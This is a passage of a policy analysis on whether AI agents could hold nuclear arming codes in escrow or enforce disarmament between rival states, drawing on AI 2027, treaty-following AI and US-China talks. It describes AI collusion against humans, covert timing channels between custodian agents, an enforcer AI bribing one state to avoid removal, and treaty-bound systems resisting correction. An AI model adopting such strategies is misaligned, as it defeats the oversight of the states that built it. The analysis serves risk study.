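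The scenario shows that such a bargain is imaginable, but not that it is likely. Its author first tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which Consensus-1 served many nations. Both ran into problems, and the author does not know whether this reflects the world or a lack of imagination. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, finds the sequence a little too fast and too optimistic, although he says similar things often happen in his group's war games.

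In a response to *AI 2027*, a forum writer called Gatlen doubts that rival AIs would cooperate so easily. The weaker AI could not check whether the stronger one was cheating while they designed the successor. Combining their values might be extremely difficult, because a model's values are not stored in one place where they can be extracted. The work would also take time, and humans might meanwhile become suspicious or build something more capable.

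Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer a lottery. Suppose a fight would have a 50 per cent chance of destroying both, a 40 per cent chance of leaving the stronger in control and a 10 per cent chance of leaving the weaker in control. They could instead agree to delete one of them at random, giving the stronger an 80 per cent chance of surviving and the weaker 20 per cent. Each would double its chance of ending up in control. But the loser would have a strong reason to resist deletion, and no stronger party exists to carry it out. The AIs would therefore face the same commitment problem that escrow is meant to solve for states.

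This is a good objection to Consensus-1, which needs rivals to merge their goals and risk everything on the result. It is less reassuring about an escrow agent, because South's AI and the agent would only need to agree on one wrong answer, which the agent could give in a single word. It is less clear what South's AI could credibly offer in return, particularly to an agent that keeps no memory and has no use for money or computing power.

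The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can organise themselves on a large scale without being asked. One agent did much of the coordination, handing out hundreds of assignments. In AISI's tests, too, an agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. But the agents on METR's message board were all pursuing a passing score and came from one developer. They had little reason to betray one another, so their cooperation is weak evidence about how AIs with opposed goals would behave.

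A panel of custodians can lose its protection against wrongful release if its members can influence one another. In the earlier example, three independent agents deciding by majority wrongly released in about 0.03 per cent of cases, although each alone would do so in 1 per cent. If the agents can communicate, and any agent that favours release can always persuade another, the chance of a wrongful release becomes 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. That is a hundred times higher than before and three times the risk with a single agent. The unilateralist's curse applies again, because any member of the panel can start the release. In practice persuasion would sometimes fail, but in July more than half of the agents on the message board joined an attack that did not concern them.

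The states would therefore have to keep the custodians apart, as OpenAI had meant to do with its agents. Even an agent with only two possible answers can send a message by choosing when to answer. If it can answer in any second of a nine-minute window, it can use the timing to send any one of more than 500 prearranged messages. Making every answer take the same time closes that channel. Requiring the custodians to read the same inputs in the same fixed format would close others, and limiting what each custodian can see and do would reduce the number of channels further.

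### Custodian or enforcer

The safest agent can therefore do almost nothing, which makes it of little use against cheating outside the store. Suppose South builds 50 warheads at a secret plant. The custodian still has South's original 1,000 under lock, and nobody has asked it a question. Even if North discovers the plant, the custodian can't inspect it, shut it down or punish anyone.

An enforcer could do all three, but to do them against South's will it would need more force than South has. An agent with that much force might also be able to ignore the people who built it.

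In theory, an enforcer could be strong enough to punish a cheat but weak enough for the two states to remove it if it went wrong. If North and South each had a military strength of 10, for example, an enforcer with a strength of 12 could defeat either of them alone, but not both together. If the honest state always helped, the enforcer could be weaker still.

The enforcer could easily outgrow that range. Its strength would only have to grow by two-thirds while the states' strength stayed the same, and AI systems have been improving much faster than armies. Removing the enforcer also requires two rivals to fight on the same side. An enforcer that wanted to stay could offer North a share of South's possessions, and together they would have a strength of 22 against South's 10. Once South was beaten, North would have no ally against the enforcer.

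Defenders of the narrow custodian can reply that it need not work alone. Kokotajlo and colleagues list other ways for states to check on each other's AI programmes, including spies, satellites, inspectors who confirm that chips are switched off, tamper-resistant monitors on the chips, and perhaps one day reliable lie detectors. States could use similar methods to look for South's secret plant. If there was proof that South had rearmed, the custodian could impose one penalty without any force of its own, by returning North's codes. South would have to weigh 50 secret warheads against the prospect of North getting back 1,000.

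This reply is strong where a small amount of cheating does little harm. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a hidden cluster with 5 per cent of a country's former computing power could do research only about 5 per cent as fast, which its rival could tolerate for a while. Fifty secret warheads facing a disarmed state are much more dangerous, and South could use them before North had remounted any of its own. The new release condition would also give North something else to fake, and North might get its codes back more easily by forging a photograph of a plant than by faking a nuclear attack.

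The best reply from supporters of an enforcer is also in *AI 2027*. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that if people learn to make a very capable AI follow a written specification, they can make it follow a treaty. The AI would have the power to overrule its makers but would not use it. They say this is impossible today but would be easy once researchers had solved the problem of controlling such systems.

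They also explain how two rivals, North and South, could hand over power without trusting each other. Each gradually replaces its AI systems with the treaty-bound one, under the other's supervision. If South reneges when the handover is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight all of North's infrastructure as well as the 30 per cent of its own that is now bound by the treaty. If the two countries started out equal, South would have 0.7 of a country's power against 1.3. The new systems would also be required to track down any data centres that South had hidden.

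The protection takes time to develop if the countries are unequal. Suppose South starts with one and a half times North's infrastructure. When a fraction *x* has changed over, South controls 1.5(1 − *x*) and faces 1 + 1.5*x*. South has the advantage until *x* reaches one-sixth, so North would be at risk until then. The states could reduce this risk by having South go first.

A more serious difficulty is that the mechanism cannot distinguish cheating from correction. If South's engineers find a real flaw in the treaty AI when the handover is 30 per cent complete, and South tries to stop, the part already handed over will resist, just as it would if South were cheating. Each step makes the agreement harder to leave, whatever the reason. Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* takes over through much the same procedure. The appendix's hopeful version differs from the story's disaster in whether the AI has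 the goals it was meant to have.

North and South can put the choice in the form they used for releases. Let *a* be the probability that the agent is faithful. Let *B* be what a faithful enforcer would add to a faithful custodian by stopping outside cheating, and let *H* be the extra harm that an unfaithful enforcer could do. The enforcer is the better choice only if

*a* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If the extra harm is 99 times the extra benefit, the states need to be 99 per cent sure of the agent. An unfaithful custodian could cause North to lose a war, whereas an unfaithful enforcer could deprive both states of control over their own future, as it does in the story, so *H* is probably very large. *B* might also be large if secret rearmament would otherwise lead to nuclear war, and people who expect that will accept less certainty about the agent. But an audit that finds a hidden flaw in little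 more than half of test models cannot justify a value of *a* near 99 per cent, and a patient agent's clean record would not raise it.

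## How much authority states might give the agent

Engineers can limit an agent's authority to what they can check, but governments would also have to be willing to grant that authority. The nuclear powers have agreed on very little about AI so far, and their leaders' statements are mostly about keeping people in charge.

### Promises of human control

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known promise when they met in Lima in November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made a similar point.

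The US Congress put a related policy into law the following month, in section 1638 of the *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* for fiscal year 2025. Under this policy, the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether in how the weapons function, in how crews confirm that an order is genuine, or in the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the sentence from the law. The sentence uses "should", and the section's heading includes "Sense of Congress", so the policy probably guides officials more than it binds them.

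On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025). The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated the weapons. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state opposed this one or abstained.

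The United States voted no, and its delegation complained that a companion resolution on military AI would lead towards a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A government that objects to informal exchanges in Geneva on those grounds would presumably object more strongly to a shared escrow agent.

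All three texts rule out a machine that can launch weapons by itself. An escrow agent is a harder case, because it only returns codes and a person would still have to order the strike. Even so, giving an AI sole power to release the codes seems to violate the spirit of the texts. North's president would have nothing to decide until the agent had concluded that South had attacked, so the agent would control whether a human could decide at all. The Lima wording may leave room to argue that the decision to use the weapons stays human, but that argument is weak for the same reason.

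Whether an AI may block a release depends on what "human control" means. Nuclear planners want a weapon never to fire without a proper order and always to fire with one. If human control means only that no weapon fires without a person's decision, an AI that can block a release adds protection. If it also means that a president's order will be carried out, such an AI takes control away. The Lima statement fits the narrower meaning well. The American statute is harder to reconcile with an AI that can block a release, because wrongly blocking one would stop the weapon from functioning. An AI that only advises conflicts with none of the texts, as long as people actually make the decision.

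### Four grades of authority

The agent's possible roles run from giving an opinion to commanding force.

| Role of the AI | Who can release the codes | Who can block a release | What the states must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The human key holders | The human key holders | That its reading of the evidence is accurate and even-handed |
| One required key | The AI and the human key holders together | The AI, or any human whose key is required | That it will agree when the condition is met, that it is the agreed program, and that it will be running when needed |
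| Sole custodian | The AI alone | The AI alone | All of the above, and that it will never release without cause |
| Enforcer | The AI alone | The AI alone, and it can also stop states from using weapons outside the store | All of the above, and that it will stay faithful when nobody can remove it |

An AI that only advises needs the least verification because people can overrule it, but if they rarely do, it could become the sole custodian in practice. Suppose the AI wrongly recommends release in 1 per cent of reviews and two officials must both approve. If each independently catches half of its mistakes, wrongful releases fall to 0.25 per cent of reviews. If each catches only one mistake in twenty, because time is short and the AI is usually right, the rate is 0.9 per cent. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, interviewed for VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*,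 expects commanders to start relying on AI in this way in wartime unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

Giving the agent one required key guards against a different danger, that the human keyholders panic or collude. But the key also gives the agent a veto, so North would have to trust it almost as much as if it were the sole custodian, unless North kept some warheads outside the arrangement. Auditors have done poorly at finding hidden loyalties. A cautious government might therefore accept the agent as an adviser, or give it a required key for the part of the arsenal the government could do without, but it would have little basis for giving the agent more authority than that.

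### Why Moscow refused a common custodian

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a US proposal for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the controls were working. No state would be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

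Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, and controls would come afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. When the twelve-member commission voted at the end of December, ten members approved the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Moscow could see from that vote how an authority without a veto would decide its disputes with Washington. Gromyko told the Security Council in March 1947 that a majority in the control body might make one-sided decisions, and that the Soviet people could not rely on its goodwill.

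A state does not have to expect to lose most votes to refuse. In the deposit game, South gets 3 if both states give up their warheads and 1 if both stay armed. Suppose that facing an armed rival with no weapons is worth −10 to South, and let *q* be the probability that the custodian at some point rules against South in a way that leaves it in that position. South should join only if

3(1 − *q*) − 10*q* > 1,

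which means that *q* must be below 2/13, or about 15 per cent. If there is a 2 per cent chance of such a ruling each year, the total passes 15 per cent in the ninth year. South would therefore reject a permanent custodian that it expected to rule against it in this way only once in fifty years.

The fear of being outvoted may not have been decisive in 1946. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and might have turned down any plan that stopped it. The Soviet Union also had a serious objection to the order of the steps, since it would have had to open its uranium deposits to a survey while the United States still had bombs. But a state that expects to be outvoted has more reason to want its own weapons first, so the fear would have strengthened these other motives.

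An AI custodian partly meets Gromyko's objection because it has no delegates and so no majority. But people would still write its rules, choose its training data and approve its successor, and if a majority could make those decisions, South would be outvoted indirectly. If there are only two depositors, neither can outvote the other, but they can deadlock. Bringing in neutral states to break a deadlock, whether as key holders or as builders of a third agent, also creates a majority that one depositor may expect to be against it.

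### Whether relying on AI would change this

Proponents of an AI enforcer expect this resistance to fade as leaders come to depend on AI for other work. They may be right about the dependence. Liao told VOA that China's army already wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries, and a rival that feared being slower would have to do the same.

But leaders would be relying on systems that their own side had built and could switch off. Stalin depended heavily on Soviet physicists in 1946, and this did not make him more willing to hand Soviet uranium to an international board of experts. Trust in South's AI would carry over to the common agent only if South's AI examined that agent and vouched for it. The endorsement would be reliable only to the extent that South's AI was honest and competent, and in the Consensus-1 stories this kind of advice misleads the governments.

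Current public promises to keep humans in charge are another reason states might limit the agent's authority. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Leaders might break such promises in a frightening enough crisis. Still, a president who had repeated them for years would find it politically difficult to announce that a machine now held the arming codes, and voters would become more alert to the issue as dependence on AI grew.

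The argument is better as a forecast than as a justification, because leaders may well give AI more authority as they get used to it, even without better evidence that the added authority is warranted.

### A panel of human trustees

States that will not trust a shared AI could give the codes to people instead. Suppose seven trustees each hold a share of North's code. North names two, South names two, three come from neutral countries, and any four together can release the code. Human trustees can question a witness and notice when a situation is unlike anything the drafters imagined. Judging by the panels compared earlier, their errors are also less alike than those of AI models.

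The trustees would be slow, though, and easy to find. If each has an 80 per cent chance of answering within nine minutes, and all would vote for a justified release, the chance that at least four of the seven answer in time is 97 per cent. But South's two appointees would probably not vote to rearm North, so North needs four of the other five, and the chance of getting them in time is only 74 per cent. If South can also cut off two of the neutral trustees, release becomes impossible. A longer deadline would help if trustees were asleep, but not if they had been kidnapped. Both states would have to trust that nobody had bribed or threatened enough trustees to decide the vote, and the trustees' families would need protection for as long as the deposits lasted.

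The panel meets every demand for human control in the UN resolution and the Lima statement, but it probably would not satisfy the nuclear powers. Section 1638 protects the execution of the President's decisions, and a president loses control whether a panel in Geneva or a program refuses to hand over the codes. Baruch's authority would also have consisted of people. These governments want to keep national control, and "human control" describes that only when the humans are their own.

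### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose a way to bind states while letting each keep its own AI agents. A treaty-following agent generally obeys the state that deploys it but refuses any action that would violate a designated treaty. The idea extends earlier work on AI agents that obey domestic law.

The states would first negotiate an "AI-guiding treaty" written for the purpose. Each would then configure its own agents to treat it as a limit on which goals they accept and how they pursue them. The agents would work in logistics, intelligence or the economy, and would interpret the treaty only to keep their own conduct within it. When South gave one of its agents an instruction, the agent would compare it with the treaty and either carry it out or refuse. For unclear clauses, the agents could apply the Vienna Convention's rules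 of treaty interpretation, or the treaty could supply its own rules and a body to settle disputes.

Maas and Olasunkanmi would also make each state legally responsible for what its agents do, so that South could not breach the treaty and blame its software. They base this on an updated reading of the existing articles on state responsibility. They reject making the agents legal persons as unnecessary and possibly harmful.

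Suppose the treaty forbids both states from remounting their stored warheads. South's generals order a surprise rearmament, and the agents that schedule trucks, crews and cranes refuse to help. South can still do the work by hand, but it now takes 20 days instead of four. North notices after one day, and its own agents, released from the ban by South's breach, help it rearm in four. By the earlier formula, South's lead is 1 + 4 − 20 = −15 days, so North finishes 15 days before South. Expecting this outcome deters South from breaking the treaty, even though no third party holds anything.

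If South has kept a few ordinary agents in reserve, it rearms in four days and gets a one-day lead. North has to trust that South's known agents are really bound by the treaty and that South has no unbound ones that matter. With an escrow agent, inspectors have only one machine to check. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect states and companies to run thousands or even millions of agents, though many would be copies of a few models. Treaty-following agents also constrain a state only as far as it depends on AI, because South's soldiers can drive the trucks themselves without any agent stopping them.

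The scheme still requires someone to decide what happened. North's agents will help North rearm only once they conclude that South has broken the treaty. If they are too easily convinced, North can trick them with forged evidence, and South has no say in their design. A neutral body could certify the breach, but it would then hold much of the power that the scheme was meant to spread.

The approach looks more promising for the first commitment problem, a rising state's promise to share later gains. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider deals in which the leader in AI promises to share its future benefits, which others may doubt it will do once it is far ahead. If treaty-bound agents ran most of the leader's economy, replacing them all to break the promise would be expensive. With warheads, a few hundred people with trucks can do decisive harm, so the agents' refusal provides delay and warning more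 than a guarantee.

A state that fears being outvoted could accept this arrangement more readily than a common custodian, since no majority controls its agents. Its generals might object to its agents refusing orders. An agent in the nuclear chain of command that refused an order on treaty grounds would raise the same question under section 1638 as an escrow agent that blocked a release.

### Mutual verification in *AI 2040: Plan A*

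Rivals could also watch each other instead of relying on a machine that refuses. The AI Futures Project offers its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Readers discussing the announcement say the plan restricts large data centres, deliberately slows progress in algorithms and keeps research ideas public.

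Under mutual verification, each government inspects the other, judges for itself whether the other has cheated and keeps its own means of responding. Each has to trust its own ability to notice a breach and react before the other benefits from it, rather than trust an agent's values. Applied to the warheads, this is close to Turner's strategic escrow with inspectors on both sides, and as in his plan, nobody can refuse to give anything back.

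The main dispute about the plan concerns breaches that inspectors cannot see. One reader argued that researchers might find a learning algorithm so efficient that dangerous AI could run on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power, so small groups are unlikely to find one first. Neither could prove their claim, but if the first reader is right, a treaty that relies on monitoring data centres would fail.

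Another exchange concerned what happens to mutual verification when detection fails. A reader wanted to restrict advanced research to cleared scientists, with Chinese officials permanently present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Someone asked what would keep both governments in the agreement if they learned of an algorithm so efficient that each could run it secretly. The agreement would survive only if each government feared its own system enough to leave it off, knowing that the other might not do the same.

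Fear of that kind might restrain states from building an AI that could escape them, since the builder would be among the first victims. It would do much less to deter South from keeping its 50 secret warheads, because those endanger North, not South.

As one reader understands the plan, its designers expect the treaty to break down eventually and want the delay so that AI safety research can get ahead. North and South would gain less from a pause in their nuclear rivalry unless they used the time to settle the quarrel or build a better lock.

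### Where American and Chinese talks stand

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI, but not anything resembling shared custody. Their governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. They held the first round under the current Trump administration shortly before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At the summit, the two governments agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match closely except that Washington calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

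The US-China channel for AI incidents will need rules that do not yet exist. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when an incident is serious enough to tell the other. An AI agent breaking into computers in either country would probably qualify. North and South would want a similar channel whatever else they agreed, since South could use it to explain an accidental explosion before anyone had to rule on North's codes, though North would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

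Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said in a speech that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This is the part of the agenda closest to escrow, because two states that had never tested a model together would struggle to certify one to guard their warheads.

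After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more than the Lima statement, which was only about nuclear weapons, but it is also looser. An official who approves whatever the AI proposes is "involved", so an escrow agent with a single human clerk might comply.

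It is unclear how far China shares Bessent's account. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. VOA found that none of the written statements released after the talks included the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

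It is also unclear whether the round of dialogue planned for November took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.
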